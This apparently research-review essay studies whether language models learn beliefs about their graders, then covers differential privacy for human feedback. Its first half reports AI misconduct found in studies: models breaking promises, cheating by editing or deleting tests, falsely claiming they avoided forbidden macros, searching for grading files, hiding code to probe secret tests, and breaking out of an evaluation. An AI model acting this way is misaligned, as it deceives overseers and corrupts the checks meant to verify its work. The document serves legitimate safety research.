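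An earlier version of the method, which taught the model about only one authority at a time, failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A well-meaning model might likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two authorities conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

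If R is the share of answers with feature f, the gap between the two copies is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, other wants the opposite) − logit R(grader wants the opposite, other wants f)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A positive gap means that the grader's preference outweighs the other authority's. Odds are useful here because a rate close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 73 per cent counts about as much as a rise from 95 to 98 per cent. To avoid infinite values when a feature appears always or never, Højmark and colleagues add one imaginary answer with the feature and one without it.

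They applied the method to four checkpoints from the same o3 training, training 36 copies of each to cover every pair of authorities, every feature and both directions. The average gap in the grader's favour across 14 programming tests grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever authority the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the idea that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened every gap. The growth was clear on short Python exercises, but smaller and less certain on tasks from a standard programming benchmark.

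### Promises that depend on the grader

The same method can test whether a model is honest only because it expects a reward for honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a file-editing tool, but could not complete its programming assignment without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts.

| What the documents taught | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
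|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 16 | 78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Reversing the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

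Here the beliefs came from the documents. o3's training could not have taught the model that OpenAI's leadership demands double quotation marks, because Højmark and colleagues invented that claim. The earlier reinforcement learning made the model more inclined to act on whatever it believed about the grader. This is strong evidence for reward as an incentive. The model taught 52 biases also got its beliefs from documents and its inclination to act on them from reinforcement learning.

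One result could suggest that models also learn about graders from reward. Before seeing any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, so it may already have believed this about graders. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled the leadership's demand for honesty, reasoned that its responses are usually graded on whether the tests pass, and used the forbidden tool. Thousands of scored episodes might have taught it to expect such grading. But it could also have learned this from public descriptions of reinforcement learning, and a habit of finishing tasks would produce the same rate of broken promises before the documents.

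### How far the measure can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each copy, the method should find the largest gap in favour of the authority that the copy was trained to please.

On short Python exercises, the method gave the right result for all three models. When the grader and the user disagreed about one feature, for instance, the grader-pleasing model's two copies differed by 81 percentage points in the grader's favour. On the other three tests, the method went wrong only with the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly towards the grader over the user. The researchers think training worked least well on this model. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training had moved the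 copy towards the user.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained by rewarding them for passing unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between two ways of building a list in Python, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for its cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already judged that the Kimi model adopted cheating less readily.

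The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the cheating models had learned something broader than that trick. They had become more willing to write code in a style only because a grader liked it. Reward had again changed how much the models acted on a belief about the grader, while the documents supplied the belief.

The comparison between early and late checkpoints is more reliable than the size of any one gap. If the documents about the grader were more believable than those about users, that would bias every gap, but the bias should be similar at each checkpoint. A result of zero would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked, and even then models did not always recall the new beliefs in complicated tasks. More capable models might also notice that somebody had implanted a belief and hide their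 reaction.

The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that had received no safety training, so it does not show how strongly the released o3 seeks reward. Other training runs may have different effects, though OpenAI reports that written metagaming has increased during more recent runs too.

### Thoughts about graders that Claude did not write down

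A model that never mentions its grader may still represent the grader internally. Anthropic looks for such representations with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns a model's internal activity at one token into a written description. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up claims.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety report published in April, gives two examples from training. In the first, the model was told to complete a task without macros (small programs inside a document). It used them anyway and added a line at the top of its script saying it had not. The tool used to read the model's hidden thoughts described this line as a signal to possible checkers. In the second, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, and the tool found thoughts about a grader at about 10 per cent of tokens. The instructions for that task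 mentioned reward, so the model did not need past scores to know that a grader existed. Anthropic called such cases rare and did not test whether the hidden thoughts affected what the model did.

In May, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 described reasoning about graders as a trend worth watching, though it seemed to have only modest effects on behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs in around 5 per cent of sampled training episodes that the model was aware of a grader but did not write this down.

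The most detailed study is in Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Researchers took 50 random tokens from each of many coding episodes, turned the model's activity at those tokens into descriptions, and used a Claude model to judge whether the episode showed awareness of a grader. They sorted the positive cases into nominal awareness, where the model merely represents that a grader exists, and exploitative awareness, where it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

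Both kinds were more common in training environments where Anthropic saw a high risk that the model would exploit a judge, and exploitative awareness appeared almost nowhere else. According to Digital Applied's (2026) commentary on the card, about 24 per cent of episodes in these environments showed unwritten awareness, with 6 per cent exploitative. The two studies sampled different episodes and used different procedures, so these figures do not show a fivefold rise since Opus 4.8.

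Awareness also grew during training, with a larger increase in nominal awareness. A second monitor read only the model's written reasoning and looked for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task. It flagged far fewer episodes but also found an increase. These references cannot have come from the prompt, so the model must have learned them in earlier training or from pretraining text, or made them up.

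### Suppressing awareness of the grader

Anthropic ran two further checks. In the first, researchers compared the model's activity on short descriptions of an assistant writing code with its activity on similar descriptions that also mentioned training and grading. They used the differences to find directions in the model's activity that represent awareness of a grader. Activity was closer to these directions in the high-risk environments, and closest in the episodes there that the earlier method had marked as aware. The second check used sparse autoencoders and did not detect grader awareness.

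The second check was causal. Researchers steered the model away from awareness by weakening its activity along such directions while it worked, gently enough not to damage its output. The steered model did three things less often:

- presenting minor decisions as judgment calls,
- drawing attention to its own good conduct,
- announcing that it was following the user's instructions.

The steered model also earned less reward for its behaviour, and the drop was largest with the most narrowly targeted of the three directions. Steering left the content of the model's solutions mostly unchanged, and Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misaligned tendencies.

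This is better evidence of a representation than behaviour alone, because the model had an internal state for the grader, and suppressing it reduced the kinds of behaviour the judge had apparently favoured.

Besides awareness of the grader, other features of the prompts must also have triggered the rewarded behaviour. In records of Anthropic's everyday use of the model, awareness was low. When researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like everyday use, the model showed less of the behaviour and earned less reward, but its awareness of the grader fell only modestly.

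Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released, and warns that results for the released model could differ significantly. It did not change training in direct response to concerns about grader awareness.

The model may have learned about its grader through reward. Its awareness of being graded grew where a judge scored its conduct, and that awareness helped it earn the judge's approval. But pretraining text also contains plenty of advice on how to impress a reviewer, and a model could draw on it as soon as it suspected it was being graded. To separate these explanations, Anthropic would need to know whether an early checkpoint could already predict what the judge liked. If it could, later training taught the model when to use this knowledge, and perhaps little else about the judge.

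The next version was released in September. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report, notes that some computer-use environments had rewarded guessing login details during training, and that the behaviour spread beyond them. About half of these environments had rewarded some form of cheating or left a way to cheat, and Anthropic has temporarily removed them from future training. The spread of the behaviour shows that reward taught the model a habit, but not whether the model formed a belief about the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new version also says it is among the best of the models the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. A drop in written comments about graders would therefore be weak evidence that the model had stopped thinking about them.

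### Looking for the grader

A model with tools may be able to read the grading program instead of inferring the grader's preferences from scores. Some o3 checkpoints searched their environment for the program and read it. Højmark and colleagues report that this happened in up to a third of samples on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking. In one case, a model found a grading file that checked for a certain pattern in the code, and added the pattern even though it was irrelevant to the task.

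A model can also use its submissions to get information about how it is tested. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a more recent OpenAI model, it found that the model had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. METR concluded in August 2026 that a large group of AI agents had broken out of another evaluation mainly to learn how it scored them.

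In these cases, the content of the belief came from files and experiments. Earlier rewards may have given the models a reason to look.

### A test of reward as a teacher

One chatbot learned to give bad advice to users who liked red. This example comes closest to showing that reward can teach a model a fact about its evaluators, but the chatbot may have learned only what to say to those users.

A cleaner experiment would pick two features at random from a list of 1,000 harmless ones, such as ending an answer with a question. Experimenters would train two copies of a model on the same prompts, each with a grader that favours a different one of the two features. Neither copy would see the grader's criteria or be able to search for them. If each copy then knew more about its own grader than about the other's, pretraining text could not explain the difference, because the features were assigned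 at random. A few hundred informative scores could be enough to identify a feature.

After training, the experimenters would tell each copy that a new grader dislikes whatever its old grader liked, without naming the feature. A copy that had learned only a habit would have no particular reason to drop that feature. If each copy dropped the feature its own grader liked and kept its other habits, it would have used a fact about the grader that could only have come from the scores. Even then, the copy might have inferred that fact from its own habits, since a model that can describe its habits could work out which ones training had strengthened. The experimenters could check for this by asking each copy to describe its habits before they mention a grader.

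## Differential privacy for human feedback

Thresholdout adds noise to test results so that no single test item can affect them much. Developers can use the same idea to protect the people who label their training data. If a model would have turned out almost the same whichever answer a rater preferred, nobody can learn much about that preference by studying the model.

### The definition

A training procedure M takes a dataset and produces an output, such as a set of weights. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one entry and any set S of possible outputs,

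P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The number δ allows for a rare failure, and researchers usually set it at around one in 100,000.

When δ is zero, Bayes' rule and the definition together limit what an observer can learn. Suppose an observer knows every label except one and considers both values of that label equally likely. After studying the weights, the observer can be at most 73 per cent sure of the label if ε is 1, 95 per cent if ε is 3, and 99.97 per cent if ε is 8. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore rules out very little, although real attackers may fall far short of the limit.

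If two training steps use the same data, their values of ε add up. If they use separate data, the larger value covers both.

### What counts as one entry

The definition doesn't specify what "one entry" is. Under label privacy, D and D′ differ only in which answer a rater preferred, and the prompt and answers count as public. This suits paid raters who judge texts the developer assigns, but other feedback comes from users whose own messages are sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about changing medication for Parkinson's disease. The message contains no name, but its details could identify the person, so Cho and Sun protect the whole record.

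An entry can be one comparison or everything one person contributed. InstructGPT's contractors each ranked answers to about 800 prompts on average. A budget of ε = 1 per ranking adds up to about 800 per contractor, and a factor of e^800 gives effectively no protection.

The developer must also decide who adds the noise. In the local model, raters (or software acting for them) randomise their labels before the developer sees them. In the central model, the developer collects the true labels and adds noise during training. The local model protects raters from the developer as well, but it needs much more noise.

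### Randomised response

The standard local method is randomised response, a survey technique from 1965. The rater sends the true label with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε) and the opposite label otherwise. At ε = 1, the rater sends the true label 73 per cent of the time, so the label the developer receives carries at most 1 − h(0.73) = 0.16 bits about the true one. A model trained on the received label can't learn more than that about the true label from it, by the data-processing inequality.

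The developer can make up for some of the noise with more labels. Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, show that n randomised labels are worth about as much as

((e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1))² × n

true ones. The table gives this share for several values of ε.

| ε | Chance of sending the true label | Maximum information per label | Worth of 100 labels, in true labels |
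|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.002 bits | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 bits | 6 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 bits | 21 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 bits | 58 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.996 bits | 99.9 |

They tested the method on about 38,800 public comparisons with a small Llama model. The model's win rate was 53.8 per cent before preference training. After training on randomised labels, it was 53.0 per cent at ε = 0.1, 55.4 per cent at ε = 0.5 and 60.7 per cent at ε = 2. The lack of improvement at ε = 0.1 is unsurprising, since the labels then carried only about as much information as 97 true ones. Direct preference optimisation without privacy reached 70.4 per cent, but it is a different training method, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

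### Noise from the rater or the trainer

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) compares the local and central models of differential privacy for a simple reward model. A frozen language model turns each answer into a list of d numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The trainer estimates the weights from comparisons.

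A trainer who treated randomised labels as true would conclude that raters are more indifferent than they are. Chowdhury and colleagues correct for this with a different loss. If a is the chance that the rater sent the truth, and p is the probability that the reward model gives to the label received, then

loss = −a log p + (1 − a) log(1 − p)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals 2a − 1 times the ordinary loss on the true label, a factor of 0.46 at ε = 1. The flips therefore cancel out on average, but each label gives the trainer a weaker signal.

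In the central model, the trainer uses the true labels and adds a single random term to the total loss. This increases the error much less than local privacy does, because it adds noise once instead of to every label. If we ignore constants and the number of features, the estimation error without privacy is 1/√n. Local privacy adds 1/((e^ε − 1)√n), and central privacy adds 1/(εn). With 10,000 labels and ε = 0.1, the error without privacy is 0.01, local privacy adds about 0.095, and central privacy adds 0.001.

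Chowdhury and colleagues prove that no method with local privacy can do much better than theirs when rewards are small. In the central model, a gap remains between their method's error and the lower bound they prove, and it depends on the number of features. Their experiments used only synthetic data with up to ten features, and the three errors came out in the expected order.

### Noisy gradients at every stage

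The central guarantee above holds only if the trainer finds the exact minimum of the loss, which is not feasible for a large network. The usual alternative adds noise at every training step:

1. Take a random batch of examples and compute a separate gradient (the proposed change to the weights) for each one.
2. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C to length C.
3. Average the gradients, add random noise in proportion to C, and update the weights.

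No example can shift the average by much, and the noise hides the shift that remains.

*Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Inan and colleagues, 2023) used noisy gradients in three stages: imitation of reference answers, training of the reward model, and reinforcement learning. Each stage used a separate part of the private data, so a privacy budget of ε per stage gives a total of ε, provided nobody contributed to more than one part.

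The reward model needs its own privacy protection even though the last stage adds noise. The privacy calculation for noisy gradients assumes that each update depends only on a small random batch of private data. A reward model trained without noise depends on all the comparisons, so using its scores would make every update depend on all of them too. The researchers also updated the policy only once on each batch, rather than four times as in a common implementation, because repeated use would complicate the calculation.

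They first trained GPT-2 models to write positive film reviews, using a public classifier to grade them. The largest model earned an average reward of 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.32 without privacy. No human judgments went into those rewards. A second task used people's comparisons of summaries, and privacy reduced the reward much more there. The table shows the average reward that one non-private reward model gave the finished models.

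| Model | Before any training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 1.76 |
| GPT-2 Large | −0.06 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.93 | 1.49 |

Part of each gain came from the imitation stage. In the largest model, reinforcement learning added 0.54 points at ε = 4, against 0.95 without privacy. In the two smaller models, it added only a fifth to a quarter of what it added without privacy. At ε = 1, reinforcement learning left all three models with less reward than they had after imitation. The largest model also did worse at ε = 8 than at ε = 2, which the researchers think better tuning might explain.

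### Protecting all of one rater's labels

Randomised response works poorly when the privacy guarantee has to cover everything a rater contributes. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. A rater who gives 50 labels on a total budget of ε = 3 has only 0.06 for each label, and so reports the true label just 51.5 per cent of the time. With 1,800 such raters, the 90,000 labels would carry about as much information as 81 true ones. If each rater gave 100 labels on the same budget, the 180,000 labels would carry only as much as about 40.

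Their own method, AUP-RLHF, adds the noise during training. At each step it averages the gradients from each rater's labels, so that every rater contributes one gradient however many labels they gave. It checks that most of these gradients lie close together, removes outliers, and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the rest. Averages over more labels differ less from one another, so extra labels from the same number of raters now help by reducing the noise. However, removing outliers is most likely to exclude raters with unusual preferences.

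Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with data arranged as 1,800 raters with 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries with those of the model before preference training. At ε = 8, the privately trained Gemma model won 63 per cent of the comparisons. At ε = 3 it won only 39 per cent, so training had made it worse. Other methods with the same kind of guarantee did even worse.

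For a fixed number of labels, raters are harder to protect when there are fewer of them. At ε = 3, the effective noise rose from 0.14 with five labels per rater to 0.46 with 50. A team of 40 contractors would be far harder to protect because each would supply a large share of the data, and noise strong enough to hide one contractor would also hide much of what the others agree on.

### Privacy on the reward model alone

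Cho and Sun argue that noise does less damage in the reward model than in the policy. When a policy gives an answer a very low probability, a small change to the weights can greatly change the logarithm of that probability. Training the policy directly can therefore produce very large gradients, and shrinking them distorts what the model learns. A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features has gradients of limited size, so the trainer rarely needs to shrink them.

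The method adds noise only while training such a reward model. A public language model then writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This second stage does not use the private data again, so it needs no noise.

The reason is a property called post-processing. Let f be any calculation that starts from the reward model, and let T be the set of reward models for which f gives a result in S. Then

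P(f(M(D)) is in S) = P(M(D) is in T) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in T) + δ

and P(M(D′) is in T) is the same as P(f(M(D′)) is in S). The result of f therefore has exactly the guarantee that the reward model had. The calculation could even train a whole new policy, as long as its prompts and starting model do not depend on the private data. Wu, Inan and colleagues still needed noise in their last stage because its prompts were private.

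Cho and Sun trained reward models on 32,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. On new comparisons, the models gave the preferred answer the higher score 58.9 per cent of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7 per cent at ε = 2. Policies trained with noisy gradients at the same privacy levels favoured the preferred answer 52 to 53 per cent of the time. However, the test for policies was whether they gave the preferred answer the higher total probability, and longer answers tend to have lower totals. The experiment had no version without privacy, so it does not show how much privacy reduced quality. Because accuracy hardly changed with ε, Cho and Sun suspect that the fixed features were the main limit on it.

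Their simulations allow a fairer comparison because the true rewards are known. With ε = 1, a strong Kullback–Leibler penalty and 1,000 comparisons, their policy fell short of the best one by 0.024 points. A policy trained by direct preference optimisation with noise fell short by 0.270, which made it worse than the policy it started from. A weaker penalty reduced their policy's advantage, and reversed it when there were only 100 comparisons.

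Choosing among answers also works only if at least one of the public model's answers is good. In one example, a user asked for an executive's phone number. The method picked an invented number when it had two or four answers to choose from, and a refusal when it had eight or more.

Direct training may lose less performance than those results suggest. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports performance comparable to the ordinary method's across several benchmarks and model families, under a strict limit on what the model reveals about preferences. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses post-processing differently, training a private model of preferences and combining it with public prompts to produce artificial comparisons. Developers can then train on these as often as they like without using more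 of the privacy budget.

### KL regularisation as label privacy

Ordinary training already contains some randomness, since a language model samples its answers. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this randomness can protect labels without added noise.

As in the derivation of direct preference optimisation, the best policy under a penalty of strength τ multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and then rescales. If changing one label changes each answer's estimated reward r by at most Δ, each e^(r/τ) changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/τ). The rescaling can contribute another factor of the same size, so each answer's probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2Δ/τ). One sampled answer therefore has label privacy with ε = 2Δ/τ. A stronger penalty improves the protection, as does more data,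 because each label then has less effect on the estimated rewards.

To bound Δ, Zhang, Shi and colleagues assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. They also assume that the comparisons cover every direction in the space of features, and that training finds the exact best policy. For a fixed prompt, their theorem then gives

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) × kd / (τn)

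where n is the number of comparisons, B limits the size of the feature weights, and k is larger when the comparisons cover some direction poorly. If B and k are 1, d is 100, τ is 0.1 and n is 100,000, then ε is about 0.17. Raising B to 3 raises ε to about 8, so the guarantee depends heavily on how strong the preferences are.

The theorem's guarantee covers a single answer. If somebody sees 1,000 answers, the values of ε add up to about 168 in this example. A tighter bound on the total gives about 56 if we allow a failure probability of one in 100,000, but an ε of 56 is still far too high to be useful.

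Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of any answer exactly, without sampling. The weights are also computed from the labels with no added noise. If changing one label changes the weights at all, the original and changed datasets are certain to produce different weights, and no finite ε can bound the privacy loss. A developer who relied on this theorem therefore could not release the weights or let users ask unlimited questions.

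An imperfectly trained policy can still have the guarantee if the logarithm of each answer's probability is within a fixed amount of the ideal value, but ε rises by twice that amount. Checking this for every possible answer from a large language model is impractical.

### The price of local privacy, offline and online

Wu, Thareja and colleagues also work out how much performance a policy must lose under local label privacy when training uses a Kullback–Leibler penalty. They measure this loss by how far the policy falls short of the best possible value of average reward minus penalty.

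In the offline case, the comparisons are already collected. For ε up to 1, the shortfall of their method is of the order of

1 / (τ (e^ε − 1)² n)

if we leave out logarithms and factors that depend on the rewards and the data. They prove a matching lower bound for large n, so no other method can improve on how this cost depends on ε and n. By their formula for the worth of randomised labels, a developer needs about 4.7 times as many labels at ε = 1 as without privacy, 17 times as many at ε = 0.5 and 400 times as many at ε = 0.1. The result also requires the starting model to give reasonable probability to the answers that the best policy would write.

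In the online case, raters keep labelling new pairs of answers as the model generates them. Wu, Thareja and colleagues prove that the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with the logarithm of T, multiplied by the same privacy factor, which is 4.7 at ε = 1. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million roughly doubles the logarithmic term, while the average shortfall per round falls sharply. One of the two policies that generate the answers is designed to produce pairs whose labels would be informative, so good coverage isn't needed at the start. But the algorithm would take too much computation for a large model, so the researchers ran experiments only on the offline version.

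Central privacy is cheaper in theory even when it protects whole records. Cho and Sun's bound on the shortfall is of the order of

d / (τn) + d / (τn²ε²)

The first term is the shortfall due to limited data, and the second is the shortfall that privacy adds. Ignoring constants, the second term is smaller than the first once n exceeds 1/ε², which is 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. Local privacy instead multiplies the whole shortfall, so its relative effect remains however much data is collected.

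### Whom the guarantees bind

Most of these guarantees limit what outsiders can infer about a protected label, and also what the trained model can infer from its own weights, however capable it is. Randomised response, noisy gradients and private reward models all limit how much the resulting weights depend on the label. The model's internal states and answers are computed from those weights, so the same limit covers them by the post-processing property. When a private reward model only picks among a public model's answers, the public model's weights contain nothing from the feedback.

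Randomised response protects labels even from the developer, who never sees the true ones. With the central methods, the developer holds all the raw data, which could be stolen. The theorem on Kullback–Leibler regularisation guarantees privacy only against an outsider who sees a single answer. It does not cover someone with access to the model's weights, which depend on every label without added noise.

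Each guarantee also covers only the information its noise applies to. Label privacy does not hide prompts raters wrote themselves, so a model might still recognise a rater's style. If the developer later asks the same raters to choose between checkpoints, that choice needs its own privacy budget. Protecting individual comparisons or raters also does not hide a mistake that the whole team makes.

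## Whether a limit on feedback could limit a model's picture of its evaluators

A model could gain little from knowing how one contractor labelled one answer, but it would gain far more from knowing what evaluators generally fail to notice. Differential privacy is designed to allow a model to learn general facts of this kind.

### Why individual privacy does not hide a shared mistake

Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) point out in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy does not aim to protect facts about a population. A differentially private medical study can still show that smoking is linked to lung disease, and anyone who knows that a participant smokes can then infer their raised risk. Differential privacy guarantees only that the study would have shown much the same thing without that participant.

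A blind spot that raters share is also a fact about a population, so a private training method can pass it on to the model. If nine raters in ten overlook a missing check on user input, leaving out any one rater's feedback changes almost nothing about what the model learns.

Noise does make the mistake harder to find. Suppose again that raters favour one of 1,000 features of an answer, and that the favoured feature wins 60 per cent of comparisons. Under randomised response with ε = 1, the developer receives the true label 73 per cent of the time, so the feature now wins

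0.6 × 0.731 + 0.4 × 0.269 = 54.6 per cent

of the comparisons the developer sees. Each comparison carries at most 0.0062 bits about the feature, down from 0.029, and the minimum number for finding it rises accordingly.

| Noise | Favoured feature wins | Fewest comparisons that could identify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 340 |
| ε = 1 | 54.6% | 1,600 |
| ε = 0.5 | 52.4% | 5,800 |
| ε = 0.1 | 50.5% | 138,000 |

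InstructGPT's contractors ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. Even one randomised comparison per prompt would have given 20 times the minimum number needed at ε = 1. Stronger noise raises that minimum, which delays the discovery but cannot prevent it.

The noise also weakens a sensible preference exactly as much as a mistaken one. At ε = 0.1, the developer needs 400 times as many labels to teach the model anything, and those extra labels also make up for the noise that hid the blind spot.

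### Treating the whole team as one person

Differential privacy extends to groups. If changing one rater's data changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, changing the data of k raters changes it by a factor of at most e^(kε). For 100 raters and ε = 1, that limit is e^100, or about 3 × 10^43, so the guarantee provides no protection. Zhang and colleagues note that group guarantees are meaningful only when the group is small compared with the dataset.

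A developer could instead demand ε = 1 for all 100 raters together, which leaves 0.01 for each. If these 100 are the whole team, the finished model must then come out nearly the same whatever they say. Suppose the developer only wants the model to learn which of two date formats the team prefers. The guarantee gives

P(model uses day first | team wants day first) ≤ e × P(model uses day first | team wants month first)

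If the training method treats the two date formats alike, the model learns the right one at most e / (1 + e), or about 73 per cent, of the time. A guarantee strong enough to hide the team's blind spot would also hide its choice of date format.

### Choosing which facts to hide

Pufferfish privacy, a framework from 2014, lets the developer hide some facts and release others. The developer specifies the secrets, the pairs of secrets that an observer should be unable to tell apart, and the distributions that could have produced the data. For every pair of secrets i and j, every listed distribution θ and every set T of outputs, the training procedure M must satisfy

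P(M(X) is in T | secret i, θ) ≤ e^ε × P(M(X) is in T | secret j, θ) + δ

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one entry, while Pufferfish privacy compares two situations that differ in a chosen fact, however many entries that fact affects.

Zhang and colleagues use this framework to define attribute privacy, which protects a property of a whole dataset or of the population behind it. For example, a hospital might be willing to reveal how common a disease is but want to hide what share of its own patients have it. For raters, the property of the dataset would be how often this team missed a certain fault, and the property of the population would be how often people hired in the same way miss it. The population property matters more for safety, because different people may check the model's work next year.

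One of their mechanisms adds random noise to a published figure F. Let Δ be the largest difference that the secret makes to the expected value of F. The noise then needs a variance of

σ² = 2 ln(1.25/δ) × (Δ/ε)² − Var(F | secret)

or none at all if this comes out negative. If F barely depends on the secret, the developer can publish it exactly.

In the earlier example of the short program with a missing check, F does depend on the secret if F is the share of comparisons that the short program wins. Raters choose the short program 73 per cent of the time if they overlook the fault and 12 per cent of the time if they notice it, so Δ is 61 percentage points. With ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the noise must have a standard deviation of about 300 points. Since F can only lie between 0 and 100, the noisy figure could not be used to train a model to suit the raters' taste in programs.

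Attribute privacy therefore works best when the developer can separate what the model needs from what the developer wants to hide. A team's preference for polite answers probably has little to do with its ability to spot security faults, so the developer could pass on feedback on politeness almost unchanged. But the same approval score that teaches a model to write short programs also reveals the blind spot. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) describes a similar problem when it applies attribute privacy to advertisers' data, concluding that any minimally useful system will reveal something new about its audience.

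The developer must also specify in advance what to hide from the model, which rules out blind spots that nobody has noticed. Once a blind spot is known, warning the raters about it is usually better than hiding it. That leaves known weaknesses that would cost too much to fix, such as the errors people make when they have three minutes to judge an argument about a long text.

### A limit on every secret at once

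Maximal leakage needs no list of secrets. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, define it for an observer who sees Y, wants to guess some secret U, and can learn about U from Y only through X. Here X could be all the feedback and Y the trained model. The leakage is

L = the largest value, over all secrets U, of log₂ [P(right guess after seeing Y) / P(right guess before)]

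This looks impossible to compute, since it covers every conceivable secret, but for a finite number of possible values it equals

L = log₂ Σ_y max_x P(y | x)

When randomised response at ε = 1 is applied to a single label, each of the two labels the developer might receive has a probability of at most 0.731, so L = log₂(2 × 0.731) = 0.55 bits. Someone with no idea of the true label would guess it correctly 50 per cent of the time before seeing the randomised label and 73 per cent of the time after, an increase by a factor of 2^0.55.

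A leakage of L bits can multiply the chance of guessing any secret by at most 2^L. These are the limits for a feature that the observer would otherwise have guessed one time in 1,000:

| Maximal leakage | Highest possible chance of naming the feature |
|---|---|
| 0 bits | 0.1% |
| 3 bits | 0.8% |
| 6 bits | 6.4% |
| 9 bits | 51% |
| 10 bits or more | No limit |

Issa and colleagues show that the multiplier stays the same if the observer picks which secret to guess only after seeing Y, needs only an approximate answer, or gets several guesses.

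Low mutual information doesn't guarantee that a secret is hard to guess. In one example, a system reveals an 80-bit key completely one time in eight and otherwise reveals almost nothing, while another system always reveals the first 11 bits. The mutual information is 10.2 bits for the first system and 11 for the second. Yet an observer of the first can name the whole key at least one time in eight, while an observer of the second has a chance of one in 2^69. Maximal leakage captures this difference, at 77 bits for the first system and 11 for the second. But it still averages over outcomes, so it suits a developer who can tolerate a very small chance of a complete leak.

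Noisy labels use up a leakage budget quickly. The leakages of separate labels can add up, so a budget of three bits covers five labels at ε = 1. With more noise, at ε = 0.1, it covers 42 labels, but together they teach a model only about as much as a tenth of one true label. Issa and colleagues also find that adding noise to each input separately does badly on this measure and that coarse rounding does better.

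Applying coarse rounding to training would mean allowing only a few possible results. A system with N possible outputs leaks at most log₂ N bits, whatever its inputs. If labels are used only to choose among eight finished models, the choice therefore leaks at most three bits. But the labels could then help only by identifying the best of the eight. By comparison, Marklund and colleagues found that conveying a person's preferences to a capable agent takes at least millions of bits, under strong assumptions.

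### Training with 26 bytes

A developer could train a very small update, as a middle option between choosing from eight finished models and adjusting billions of weights. An update that fits into b bits can take at most 2^b values, so it leaks at most b bits about the feedback that produced it. Such small updates can still be useful. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) raised an open model's score on maths word problems from 76 to 91 per cent with an update of 26 bytes, or 208 bits.

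Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves every original weight matrix W in place and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

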